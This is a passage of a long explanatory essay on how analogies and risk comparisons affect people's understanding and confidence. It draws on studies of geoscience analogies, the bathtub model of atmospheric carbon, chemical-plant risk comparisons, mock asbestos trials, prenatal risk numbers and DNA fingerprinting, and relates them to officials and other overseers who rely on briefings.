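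Later results from the same project are less consistent. In a summary that shares the project's title, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that simple analogies raised readers' judgments of their own understanding without improving that understanding, apparently even in excerpts of about a thousand words. A conference poster from April 2026, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, reports that simple analogies in an introductory lab course harmed both students' comprehension and the accuracy of their judgments about it. The studies found that simple analogies do not help people understand geology, but they differ on whether the analogies have no effect or do harm.

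### An experiment outside the classroom

In an experiment published in 2025, researchers at two Amsterdam universities tested 510 British adults, whose average age was 45. Each read an entry of about 220 words, laid out like a Wikipedia page, on the greenhouse effect, the carbon footprint or greenwashing (misleading advertising about a company's environmental record). One version explained the idea in plain terms. Another extended the metaphor in the name, for instance by comparing extra greenhouse gases to extra insulation on a garden greenhouse. A third mixed unrelated metaphors, describing the same gases first as a blanket and then as part of an orchestral performance.

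| | Plain | One metaphor | Mixed metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy the text seemed (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 5.35 | 5.07 |
| How well readers felt they understood it (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 5.44 | 5.18 |
| Blanks filled in correctly (0 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.08 | 3.05 |

The single metaphor produced small but statistically significant gains in the first two rows. In the third, the plain version did slightly better, but the difference fell just short of significance. Neither rating predicted how many blanks a person filled in correctly.

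This experiment comes closest to showing that an analogy can raise confidence without improving understanding, and its participants were ordinary adults. Its test of understanding was not very demanding, though. One item asked for the missing word in a sentence about greenhouse gases contributing to the "warming" of the atmosphere, which many people could have answered without reading anything. The participants already knew a fair amount about sustainability, so they may have had little left to learn from the metaphors. The metaphors also replaced about 100 words of literal explanation, and although the researchers tried to keep the facts the same, the plain version may have made the missing words easier to find. Unlike some other experiments with climate analogies, this one did not ask people to make a decision.

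### When analogies did improve understanding

Analogies raised test scores in Wiley and colleagues' second experiment, as they did for the trainee teachers in *Elaborate Analogies in Science Text*. Both texts explained which parts of the source matched which parts of the target, and kept returning to the comparison. The weather text in the Chicago study, for example, described air escaping from a balloon to show that air moves from high pressure to low. It later used the balloon again, this time blowing away a sheet of paper, to show how the trade winds push warm surface water across the Pacific.

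The geology project supports the same conclusion. In *Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom*, LaDue and Rhoades (2026) distinguish simple analogies, which typically have one point of comparison, from enriched ones, which have at least two. "Continental crust acts like a life preserver" is a simple analogy. An enriched one compares a CT scan, which builds a picture of the body from X-rays taken at many angles, with the way seismologists build a picture of the Earth's interior from the waves of thousands of earthquakes. They report that enriched analogies improved understanding and that adding images made no further difference.

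According to the project's own summary, elaboration with images improved both readers' understanding and their ability to judge it. Its example compares a spreading glacier to honey poured onto a plate. The elaborated version adds that honey is too weak to pile up in a column, so it flows outwards from where it lands and forms a wide, thin layer. This explains why a continental glacier spreads from its thickest point, whereas the original sentence only states that it does. The two accounts disagree about pictures, but both support spelling out the comparison.

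Jaeger and Wiley's 2015 texts mapped their analogies in detail, but some readers still understood less. The position of an analogy may matter. Wiley and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jaeger, Taylor and Wiley, which found that spreading an analogy through a text about the weather pattern El Niño helped students with weak spatial skills, while students with strong spatial skills did better with no analogy. The 2018 experiments can't settle whether position matters, because the researchers replaced the weakest analogy, moved the others and added a practice test at the same time.

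Textbooks can also ask readers to match the parts of an analogy themselves. *Scaffolding to Support Analogical Comparisons with Science Images* reports that students benefited from describing the shared relation and from filling in a table of matching parts, especially when they did both. The effort this takes may be useful, because a reader who can't fill in a row discovers before the test that there is something she doesn't understand.

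Explanations do not have to leave people overconfident. In the three experiments of *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025), people read about natural selection, and their confidence rose roughly in line with what they learned. Warning them that the topic was complex had no effect on their confidence, but a test before reading helped, with feedback that showed them how much they knew. These experiments were not about analogies, but they suggest that a general caution such as "this is a simplification" may have little effect on an overseer's confidence.

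### Deciding when to stop asking

An official who has five briefings and time to question one adviser is like a student who has five texts and time to reread one. If he questions the adviser whose briefing felt least clear, he is relying on his relative accuracy, which is his ability to tell which briefings he understood better than others. If it is close to zero, he might as well pick a briefing at random, and the one he misunderstood most may be the one with the most familiar comparison.

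Briefings are also short. An official who hears a technology explained in two sentences, one of them an analogy, is more like the students who rated single statements than those who read a thousand words and ran into the difficulties. No one has shown that officials respond as first-year psychology students do. But unlike the students, who expected a test, an official may never find out that he misunderstood a briefing.

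Trying to explain a topic aloud is probably the best check of understanding that a reader can do alone. In Rozenblit and Keil's studies, it lowered people's confidence, and the Chicago students judged their own understanding better after thinking about whether they could explain the topic. The drop in confidence may not last. When Rozenblit and Keil's participants then read an expert's explanation, their ratings rose again, sometimes above their starting level. Griffin and colleagues suspect that much of this recovered confidence is as mistaken as the original, because people understand expert explanations less well than they think.

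An analogy can also supply a fluent explanation that is wrong. Suppose a county official must decide whether to let a farm pump more groundwater, and an adviser tells her that an aquifer, the underground layer that holds the water, is like a sponge. Most of the students in the 2024 geology study gave a sponge soaking up water the highest possible familiarity rating. The official could easily explain to a friend that pumping squeezes the water out and rain fills the sponge again. But pumping too much water from an aquifer that contains layers of clay can permanently compact the clay, so that the ground sinks and the aquifer never again holds as much water. She needs to ask a hydrologist whether this aquifer would recover, but she is unlikely to think of the question because she already has a clear picture of a sponge.

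## Climate change explained as a bathtub and as a medical decision

Like the water in an aquifer, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, an amount that grows when more flows in than out. People add to it by burning fuel and clearing forests, while the oceans and plants remove some of it. Many people get this arithmetic wrong, and climate scientists often compare the atmosphere to a bathtub to correct them. Participants in studies of the bathtub analogy give answers that researchers can check by calculation, whereas those in the Amsterdam experiment with greenhouse metaphors filled in missing words.

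### Why the level keeps rising

Suppose a bath holds 100 litres, the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5. After two minutes someone turns the tap down to 8, and two minutes later to 5.

| Minute | Inflow | Outflow | Change | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 105 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 110 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 113 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 116 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 116 |

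Turning the tap down to 8 litres a minute slows the rise but does not stop it. If the tap stayed at 10, the bath would keep gaining 5 litres a minute until it overflowed. Yet many people think that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere stops rising once emissions stop rising, which is like expecting the water level to hold steady because the tap is left at 10.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, found this error among MIT graduate students of science, engineering, mathematics and economics. At the time, emissions were about twice the rate of removal, as in the first two rows of the table. The students read an explanation of how carbon dioxide accumulates and were then asked how emissions would have to change for its level to stabilise. Of the 212 students, 84 per cent gave answers that broke the rule that the level changes by inflow minus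 outflow, according to Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*. Nearly two-thirds thought that the level could stabilise while emissions still exceeded removal.

Pattern matching, the usual explanation for these mistakes, accounts for only some of them. People see a graph in which carbon dioxide rises and levels off, so they draw emissions that do the same. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (Xie, Hurlstone and Walker, 2018), 141 Australian students and university staff explained their answers to a similar problem. Of these, 21 per cent matched patterns, but 28 per cent knew that both flows mattered and combined them wrongly. One wrote that a constant difference between emissions and absorption would keep the concentration the same, but in the bath a constant difference of 5 litres a minute makes the water rise.

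### Testing the bathtub

*Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub* (Guy, Kashima and colleagues, 2013) reported two experiments on whether the analogy corrects the error. The first involved 100 students at an Australian university. About half read a story in which an accident at a chemical plant forces residents to run water through their baths to flush the pipes. They also read an account of carbon building up in the atmosphere, and had to match its parts to those of the story.

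All the students then learned that 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year were entering the atmosphere because of human activity and 3.1 billion were leaving it. They had to choose, on a scale from 0 to 10, the emissions rate that would stabilise carbon dioxide by 2030. The expected answer was 3.1. Some students read the two rates in a sentence and others saw them in a line graph. The second experiment used the same materials with 335 members of the Australian public.

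| Average estimate (expected answer 3.1) | Without bathtub | With bathtub |
|---|---|---|
| Students, rates in words | 5.34 | 3.92 |
| Students, rates in a graph | 5.18 | 6.13 |
| Public, both formats combined | 5.83 | 5.09 |

The bathtub analogy lowered the students' estimates by more than a quarter when they read the rates in words. It did not help when they saw the rates in a graph, and the apparent increase in their estimates was small enough to be chance. Among people who had read the analogy, 17 per cent of the students and 11 per cent of the public gave exactly 3.1 when the rates were in words, but nobody did when the rates were in a graph.

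That last comparison slightly disadvantages the graph, because the written version gave the number 3.1, while readers of the graph presumably had to estimate it by eye. But the graph also raised the public's average estimate from 4.86 to 6.06, too large a change to attribute to careless reading. Guy and colleagues recommend against using such graphs with the public, because people tend to extend whatever trend a line shows.

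The analogy helped, but only modestly. Even in the best student group, five out of six missed the expected answer. The public's improvement was only borderline statistically significant, and it was clearest among people who had finished school but not gone to university. A lower estimate also doesn't necessarily show understanding, because the story might have led readers to choose a lower number merely by alarming them. The bathtub group had also read a plain account of carbon accumulation alongside the story. If the other groups had not, some of the improvement was due to that account.

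Sterman and Booth Sweeney suspected that misunderstanding accumulation makes people complacent, because someone who thinks that the level responds at once to emissions can reasonably wait for serious harm before cutting them. In the student experiment, 81 per cent of those who had read about the bath wanted to act now even at significant cost, against 52 per cent of the others. But students who wanted to act now were no more accurate than those who preferred cheap, gradual steps (their average estimates were 5.17 and 5.10), so the analogy seems to have changed attitudes in some way other than by correcting the misunderstanding. It may have frightened students, since it included a chemical accident. The shift in attitudes did not appear in the public sample as a whole.

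Xie and colleagues also found that a correct answer did not predict which policy people preferred. In Sterner and colleagues' study, 93 per cent of those who gave an opinion favoured strong action, although only about a fifth of participants had solved the main problem at the first attempt. Participants in both studies were already worried about the climate, so understanding the problem could have made little difference to their views. Even so, many people support deep cuts without being able to explain why smaller ones would not be enough.

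### Knowing how a bath works and thinking of it

Other comparisons have had similar results. In *Managing our debt* (Newell, Kary and colleagues, 2013), 25 students set emissions for each decade of the century, and two brought them down to meet absorption in time. Another 25 got the same problem with advice to think of it as managing a debt, with emissions as spending, and seven succeeded. A third group of 25 worked on a debt problem that didn't involve climate, and 13 succeeded. The researchers ran the groups one after another and did not assign students to them at random. The debt analogy may also have helped partly by luck, because people worried about debt think of spending less, and cutting emissions is right here even for someone who hasn't understood the problem.

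Moxnes and Saysel, in *Misperceptions of Global Climate Change*, found the same gap between solving a familiar problem and using it to solve an unfamiliar one. Among their 251 students, who used a simple simulator, those managing a leaky balloon did better than those managing the atmosphere, although the same equation governed both. But Guy and colleagues note that the participants Moxnes and Saysel asked to imagine the atmosphere as a balloon overestimated emissions more than any other group.

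Gentner and Gentner's reservoir group failed partly because they did not know how stacked tanks behave, but most people know how baths behave. Sterner and colleagues first asked 214 people taking an online course on sustainability to choose between graphs of future emissions and uptake, and only 21 per cent chose correctly. The researchers then split the participants into three groups. One group had to say how inflow and outflow must compare for the water in a bath to stop rising, and 70 per cent answered correctly. A second group answered the same question about carbon dioxide, and 54 per cent were correct, though only 26 per cent of that group had solved the graph problem a few minutes earlier.

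Sterner and colleagues conclude that people know how accumulation works but not when to use that knowledge, which suggests that the bathtub analogy teaches them something they already know. The 63 people in the third group read an explanation of carbon dioxide as water in a bath and then tried the graph problem again. Their success rate rose from 22 to 30 per cent, or about five more people, which could easily be chance. Among those who answered the question about the bath instead, it rose only slightly more, from 17 to 29 per cent. The researchers take this as support for the idea that people learn more from answering a question than from reading an explanation, but the difference between the two gains is too small to show that.

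A short conversation did better than any of these. Xie and colleagues had some participants discuss the problem online for ten minutes in groups of four. Before the discussion, 41 per cent of them had the right answer, and afterwards 61 per cent did. This is a fairer comparison than with the groups' joint answers, 75 per cent of which were right. Two groups found the right answer although none of their members had chosen it alone. Participants told to spend the ten minutes questioning their own assumptions did not improve, and four-fifths of them typed nothing.

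Explaining the causes directly may work too. In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) had people run a simulated economy and try to double its size. Growth produced emissions, emissions produced warming, and warming eventually held back growth. People who received an explanation of these links at the start, without the bathtub analogy, came closer to the best possible strategy and avoided dangerous warming.

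### The drain does not stay the same

When the bathtub analogy helps, it is because it includes the one relation the question depends on, that the level changes by inflow minus outflow. Gentner and Smith (2012) use the bathtub as an example of analogy. An official deciding whether freezing emissions at today's rate would stop carbon dioxide from rising can reason that a tub keeps filling while water enters faster than it drains, so carbon dioxide would keep rising as long as emissions exceed uptake.

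Now suppose that she has to choose a final target for emissions. The bath in the table has a drain that always removes 5 litres a minute, so she will conclude that halving emissions is enough. But the atmosphere's drain does not stay the same. Moxnes and Saysel describe it with the equation

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = E - aC$$

where *C* is the carbon in the atmosphere above its pre-industrial level, *E* is yearly emissions and *a* is the share of that extra carbon that the oceans and land absorb each year. The level holds steady when *E* equals *aC*. To match the twentieth century, Moxnes and Saysel had to set *a* at 0.0233. To match two official scenarios for the twenty-first, they had to lower it to 0.013, because the capacity to absorb carbon declines.

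The students' target was to hold the extra carbon at 300 billion tonnes. With the first value, the world could emit 0.0233 × 300, or about 7.0 billion tonnes a year, a little less than the 8 billion emitted in 2000. With the second, it could emit 0.013 × 300, or 3.9 billion, about half the 2000 level. The official can't tell from the bathtub analogy which value is correct.

Even this equation is too optimistic, because it implies that some emissions could continue forever. Bathwater that drains away is gone, but carbon that leaves the atmosphere moves into oceans, plants and soils, which exchange it with the air. Before industry, these exchanges roughly balanced. Sterner, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) explain in *'Out into space?'* that the oceans and land now take up carbon mainly because human emissions keep upsetting that balance. If emissions fall, so does uptake. Warming reduces uptake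 further, because warm seawater holds less carbon dioxide than cold.

So a person who applied the bathtub analogy perfectly would cut emissions to 3.1 billion tonnes, the answer Guy and colleagues expected, and leave them there. The level would hold at first, but it would start to rise again once uptake fell below 3.1 billion, as the bath would if the drain slowed to 4 litres a minute with the tap still at 5. Net emissions eventually have to reach zero, and in the correct graph in the 2019 study, emissions drop to meet uptake and then both decline together.

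The tests of the analogy could easily miss this hidden difference. Guy and colleagues asked a question that can be answered correctly by assuming a fixed drain, so their participants could score full marks and still choose the wrong long-term target. Spiro's remedy of adding a second picture would fit here. The second picture could show the drain running into another bath. As that bath fills, the flow between the two slows, and the only way to stop the water rising is to turn off the tap.

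### The medical comparison

The bathtub analogy doesn't address whether cutting emissions is worth the cost, or how to decide when nobody knows exactly what harm is coming. Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017), in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, tested analogies that might. In two online studies with Americans, they compared climate change to a medical decision, to preparing for a disaster and to a courtroom trial. They wanted to draw attention to seven features of climate change that matter to a decision. For example, nobody knows when or where serious damage may occur, the problem is unprecedented and gets worse over time, and limiting it involves trade-offs.

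A medical analogy might suit climate change because a patient with a progressive disease may have to start an unpleasant treatment before the doctor can say how bad the disease will get. Most people have faced a similar choice, or watched a relative face one, and they don't usually think that a doctor who is unsure how the disease will progress knows nothing about it.

When Raimi and colleagues pooled the two studies, they found that the analogies did not improve people's knowledge of climate facts. This is unsurprising, since knowing about medicine doesn't teach anyone those facts. But people found the medical analogy helpful, and it made them better at recognising several of the seven features. This was especially true of political conservatives, whom climate messages in the United States often have trouble reaching. The effects were weak, and Raimi and colleagues suggest that political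 ideology may overwhelm most attempts to explain climate change.

Recognising that a decision involves uncertainty and trade-offs is useful to an overseer, perhaps more useful than another fact about carbon. But it does not settle the decision, and climate change differs from a medical decision in ways that could. A patient who delays treatment mostly risks his own health, whereas a country that delays cutting emissions gets the benefit itself while people elsewhere and people not yet born bear much of the harm.

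Doctors also often recommend waiting. It can be sensible to only monitor a slow-growing tumour, because treatment will still work if the tumour starts to grow. An official who thinks of climate change this way could wait for clearer symptoms, but by then carbon dioxide levels would be higher and would stay high long after she acted. Even an official who compares climate change to a more urgent disease, and agrees to treat it at once, might accept a freeze on emissions as the treatment.

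## Chemical plants and medical tests: comparing an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one

Comparing one risk with another usually gives people only a number, whereas comparing climate change to an illness gives them a way of thinking about a decision. When a chemical plant's manager tells neighbours that its emissions are less dangerous than driving, driving is the source, the emissions are the target, and the mapping matches one chance of death with another.

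The manager usually hopes that the neighbours will carry over a conclusion as well. *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* (National Academies Press, 1989) describes the usual argument that because people accept driving, which kills about 240 in every million Americans each year, they should accept something that kills 10 in a million. By the same reasoning, a homeowner could ignore a faulty gas stove because fire kills only about a tenth as many people as driving.

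People accept the danger of driving because it gets them to work, they chose it and they control the car. In Gentner's terms, their acceptance belongs to a connected system of relations that includes the death rate as only one part. The manager's comparison carries over the death rate and the acceptance but leaves out most of the reasons for that acceptance. It may still usefully show the neighbours roughly how large the risk is, but whether they should accept it is a separate judgment.

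### A ranking for plant managers

In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) tried to work out which comparisons a community would tolerate. They sorted comparisons into five ranks, from most to least acceptable. Their examples concern an imaginary plant that makes ethylene oxide in a town of 3,500 people. Hospitals use the gas to sterilise instruments, and it may cause cancer.

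| Rank | What the manager compares the risk with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a legal standard, or another estimate | Emissions are half the permitted level |
| 2 | The risk of an alternative, or the same risk elsewhere | The only known substitute is 50 times as risky |
| 3 | The risk at its peak, or all causes of the same harm | About 875 of the 3,500 will get cancer anyway |
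| 4 | Costs, benefits, or another cause of the same disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the risk |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Lightning carries at least 140 times the risk |

Covello and colleagues based the ranking on experience and on how much each comparison would strain the neighbours' trust. They thought that a manager who mentioned driving or smoking would seem to be telling drivers and smokers that they had lost the right to object to his plant. Telling mothers that the emissions were less dangerous than the peanut butter they fed their children would be as bad or worse. (Peanut butter can contain aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer.)

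The ranking concerns how listeners will react to a comparison, not how much they will learn from it. A manager who announces that emissions have fallen by 40 per cent makes a first-rank comparison, but the neighbours still don't know whether the risk was large to begin with. A comparison with an unrelated risk, such as lightning, at least gives them some idea of how large the plant's risk is.

The comparison gives neighbours the right idea only if the arithmetic is correct. In the manual, Covello and colleagues introduce the plant's risk as 0.007 extra cancers per 3,500 people *per year*, but their sample speeches give the same figure for *70 years*. If the yearly figure were right and the X-ray comparison were based on the 70-year one, the plant would be 35 times as dangerous as the X-ray instead of half as dangerous. A neighbour who heard only the X-ray comparison would have no way to notice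 the discrepancy.

### Testing the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's sample statements. The researchers found no correlation between these judgments and the manual's ranking. The groups rated even the comparisons with unrelated risks fairly well.

Slovic and Covello, two of the manual's three authors, replied with Nancy Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They accepted that critics of unrelated comparisons might have been too harsh, but gave reasons for caution. Roth's participants had imagined advising a manager who was about to address a worried but peaceful community, and an angry one might react differently. In the sample statement about unrelated risks, the manager also apologized for comparing apples and oranges and said he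 only wanted to put the size of the risk in context. Managers who use such comparisons to argue that a risk is acceptable usually leave out these qualifications.

Both objections were reasonable, and Branden Johnson tested them in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). Johnson gave the statements to more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a second scenario with local risks, open conflict and a manager the townspeople did not know. The ranking failed again in both scenarios. People also disagreed so much that no single ranking could have described their judgments.

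In a further study, *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) added a sentence to some of the comparisons: "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The 303 participants rated those comparisons no worse than the others. They were just as likely to suspect the manager of trying to win them over whether or not he included the sentence, so perhaps it only confirmed what they already assumed.

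When Peter Sandman, the manual's third author, put the chapter online in 2001, he conceded that research had not supported all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions". He maintained that the warning about the worst comparisons still held for people who were already outraged. Johnson's later results are evidence against that claim, but they are not decisive, because filling in a questionnaire about an invented factory is less intense than attending a public meeting about a real one.

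More importantly for an overseer, people can like a comparison without learning much from it. Every comparison in Johnson's 2004 study received a positive average rating, but reading them did not significantly lower people's estimates of the factory's risk. A manager who asked the audience whether his comparison was helpful would have received positive feedback.

### What a matched number hides

Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant, and that it gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in any year. The danger could be a pollutant that harms each person independently of the others. It could also be a storage tank that would kill everyone if it burst. The expected number of deaths is the same:

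$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.01 \text{ a year}$$

Almost everything else is different.

| | Pollutant | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that anyone dies in a year | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that two or more die in a year | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 die in a year | 1 in 10<sup>5000</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
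| Chance that anyone dies within 50 years | 39% | 0.05% |

The dangers from the pollutant and the tank are each 24 times smaller than that of driving. But road accidents mostly kill people in ones and twos, so a listener who thinks of driving will probably picture the pollutant rather than the tank, which could kill many people at once. That could be a serious mistake for a town council choosing a site for a new fire station, because it should not build one next to the tank.

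The tank will very probably never hurt anyone, while the pollutant has a substantial chance of killing somebody within 50 years, so the tank isn't worse in every way. A resident who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer either one, but a council that also cares whether the town survives does. The comparison with driving doesn't help the council see why.

The two estimates also differ in how easily anyone can check them. Suppose the plant has run for 35 years without killing anybody. If the estimate for the pollutant is right, the chance of that record is about 70 per cent, but if the true risk is ten times higher, it is only 3 per cent. The record is therefore decent evidence that the estimate is not far too low, provided that doctors can tell which deaths the pollutant caused, which is often impossible with cancer. For the tank, the corresponding chances are 99.97 and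 99.65 per cent, so the same record would be almost no evidence about whether the engineers underestimated the risk tenfold.

Driving has a well-known death rate because officials count the deaths, but the risk from a chemical plant is often estimated from experiments on mice and a chain of assumptions. In the manual's sample speeches, the company's best estimate is 0.001 extra cancers in the town, the state's worst-case estimate is 0.007, and the local branch of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates 0.07. A manager who says the risk is "less than driving" might be right on all three estimates, but he doesn't tell the neighbours that they differ by up to a factor of 70.

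Covello and colleagues note that people also care about whether they chose a risk and whether they can control it. Control has practical consequences, though an engineer might dismiss both concerns as feelings unrelated to safety. A driver who learns that the roads are more dangerous than she thought can slow down or take the train, while a neighbour who learns the same about the plant can only move house or try to make somebody else act. Choice matters because a person who takes a risk for her own benefit has no one else to blame.

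Comparing two similar hazards avoids some of these problems, but listeners may assume that the hazards share more than their level of risk. Ann Bostrom, one of Roth's co-authors, used the phrase "lead is like mercury" in the title of a 2008 paper on risk comparisons. A parent who hears it could correctly conclude that small amounts of lead may harm a young child's brain without obvious symptoms. She might also conclude that she should watch which fish the child eats to avoid lead. Fish is a major source of mercury, but lead comes mostly from things like old paint, dust and water pipes.

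### When someone points out the differences

Slovic and colleagues supported their reply to Roth with a mock-trial experiment. The 117 participants, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, decided whether a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school had exposed pupils and staff to an unreasonable risk. All of them learned that three years at the school would cause an estimated 0.23 deaths per million pupils, or about 1 in 4 million.

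One group received only this figure. Another also saw a chart of other risks and read testimony from a defence expert, who said he would have no concern about his own family attending the school. The chart listed 88,000 deaths per million people from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet drink with saccharin, 41 from chest X-rays, 11 from daily peanut butter and 4 from living in a brick house. A third group saw all this and then read a critique by an expert for the school.

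| | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk figure only (30 people) | 3.53 | 54% |
| With chart and defence expert (27) | 2.48 | 30% |
| With chart, defence expert and critique (60) | 3.53 | 52% |

The chart made people much less worried, but the critique completely cancelled this effect. It also mattered whether people saw the chart before or after answering. When the first group saw it after answering, 21 of the 30 lowered their risk rating and none raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

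The chart probably moved people's estimates of the risk in the right direction. Slovic and colleagues note that technical studies have generally found the risk to pupils to be very small, and far lower than the risk to the workers who would have to remove the asbestos. The critic objected that an average could hide much higher levels during repairs, but he agreed that the risk might be very low. His other arguments were about acceptability: the children had not chosen the risk, they got nothing in return for it, and accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. These are good reasons to reject the defence expert's conclusion, but they give little reason to think the asbestos more dangerous. Yet the risk ratings went all the way back up, as if people had rejected the expert's risk estimate along with his argument.

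Neither expert mentioned that the chart compared risks over different lengths of time. Peanut butter looks 48 times as dangerous as the school, but the school's figure covers three years and peanut butter's covers a lifetime. If a lifetime is 70 years, a year of peanut butter is only about twice as dangerous as a year at the school. A parent with one child there can reasonably use the three-year figure, but a school board deciding whether to leave the asbestos in place for decades needs to count every pupil who will pass through the building.

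Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the mock trial and found the same two effects, but much weaker. People's existing beliefs, such as how likely cancer is after any exposure to a carcinogen, mattered more than the chart or the critique. He also tried a version in which the defence expert raised the likely criticisms first and dismissed them, and people who read it were less likely to change their minds after the critique. This tactic can help an expert defend a fair comparison, but it would presumably work for an unfair one too, so an overseer needs to hear the objections from someone other than the person defending the comparison.

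### Telling a large risk from a small one

The mock jurors rated a risk of 1 in 4 million at about the middle of the scale when they were given only the figure. This result illustrates the best argument for risk comparisons, which is that many people have great difficulty interpreting a small probability on its own. People can also underestimate a risk. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), patients often regard a 20 per cent chance of breaking a bone as low or intermediate, while doctors consider it high.

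Pighin, Bonnefon and Savadori (2011), in *Overcoming number numbness in prenatal risk communication*, found that even an elevenfold difference in probability can have little effect on how large a risk seems. Pregnant women read about a doctor who tells a patient that her child has either a 1 in 28 or a 1 in 307 chance of a condition. The women rated the first probability as larger when the condition was Down syndrome, but their ratings did not differ significantly when it was insomnia.

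In a second study with 461 women, the doctor added that the risk was "above average". The women now distinguished between the two numbers for insomnia as well. They could not have learned from the remark which risk was larger, because the doctor made it about both. Pighin and colleagues suggest that a doctor who mentions a mild condition without comment seems to signal that it isn't worth thinking about, and that the remark made the women pay attention to the number.

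Comparisons with other numbers can also help some people. In two experiments reported in *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2013), participants judged the risk of a chromosomal abnormality, which was low (such as 1 in 5,390), medium (1 in 770) or high (1 in 110). Their ratings of the three levels differed significantly only when they were given two other risks for comparison. The second experiment also measured numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and found that the comparison helped only people with high numeracy.

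So the people who most needed help did not get it. They may also be less likely to ask for it, since *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, a review, cites evidence that people with low numeracy are less willing to take part in decisions about their own treatment. Juries weighing DNA match probabilities will usually include people with high and low numeracy, and so will the users of an AI system that comes with an accuracy figure.

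Doctors sometimes try to make a probability concrete by asking patients to imagine drawing a ball from a jar. If the risk of catching malaria on a trip is 1 in 200, the jar holds 199 white balls and one red one. The analogy is accurate because the chance of drawing the red ball is exactly the chance of catching malaria. Barilli, Savadori and colleagues (2010), in *From chance to choice*, found that imagining the draw made both catching malaria and winning a million euros in a lottery seem less likely. In their second experiment, only the more forceful of two versions had this effect. We can't tell whether the lower ratings were better, because there is no correct place for 1 in 200 on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high".

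A related test does have a right answer. A risk of 1 in 200 is the same as a risk of 5 in 1,000, so people should rate them equally. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found that they don't. Patients in an Italian maternity ward rated 1 in 200 at an average of 3.8 out of 7 and 5 in 1,000 at 3.1. Other patients from the ward, who also read about the jar, gave almost the same ratings, 3.7 and 3.1. The jar didn't correct the mistake, and there is no sign in these ratings that it made malaria seem less likely either.

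Showing the affected and unaffected individuals as rows of icons worked better. People who saw the icons rated 1 in 10 and 10 in 100 almost identically (5.9 and 6.0 on an 11-point scale), whereas people who didn't see them gave ratings of 7.4 and 5.6. The picture's effect was only just statistically significant, and only on a lenient test. The researchers also put the malaria question to 56 doctors, who rated both versions at 4.5 and so may not realise that their patients respond to the two versions differently.

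Many doctors seem to make up their own comparisons. In focus groups for *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy* (2025), one general practitioner described explaining a rare event by comparing it with being run over by the bus that uses the narrow street outside the practice. The doctor doubted that the estimate was accurate. The comparison would also fail for a patient who had recently had a near miss with the bus and so did not think of it as a rare danger. Participants with limited health literacy did not find these comparisons useful, and some experts worried that they belittle patients' fears. People who write information for patients seem to avoid such comparisons. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 guides to medical choices and found none that compared a risk with something like a car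 accident.

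## DNA evidence presented to juries as a fingerprint

Jurors weighing DNA evidence usually hear a very small probability, as the chemical plant's neighbours did, but the name "DNA fingerprinting" also compares the evidence to a fingerprint. In 1985 the British geneticist Alec Jeffreys and his colleagues described "fingerprints" of human DNA in the journal *Nature*, and lawyers soon took up the term. In 1988 Judge Joseph Harris had to decide whether prosecutors could use the method in the New York case *People v. Wesley*. He called it "DNA fingerprinting" throughout his opinion and thought that, if it worked, it could be the greatest advance in the search for truth since cross-examination.

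The comparison was accurate in several important ways. Everyone except an identical twin has unique DNA, and it is the same in nearly every cell of the body, so a laboratory can compare a bloodstain with a suspect's hair root. Police can store DNA profiles in a database and search it, as they do with fingerprints. A profile that clearly differs from the suspect's also rules him out as the source.

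A laboratory compares only a small part of a person's DNA. About three million of the three billion base pairs vary from person to person, and Lifecodes, the company whose test Harris was considering, looked at four sites. Two people with different DNA can therefore have the same profile, so the laboratory has to estimate the random match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person would have the same profile as the sample. Lifecodes put the average at 1 in 840 million for white Americans and 1 in 1.4 billion for Black Americans.

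The company got these figures by multiplying. If 1 in 100 people have the feature found at each of four sites, the chance of having all four is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

but only if the features are independent. If everyone with the first feature also had the second, the right answer would be 1 in a million. Geneticists argued for years about how far such links distorted the figures, for example because people often have children within their own ethnic group. Nobody multiplies anything when comparing two fingerprints by eye, so the name gave jurors no reason to think of this problem.

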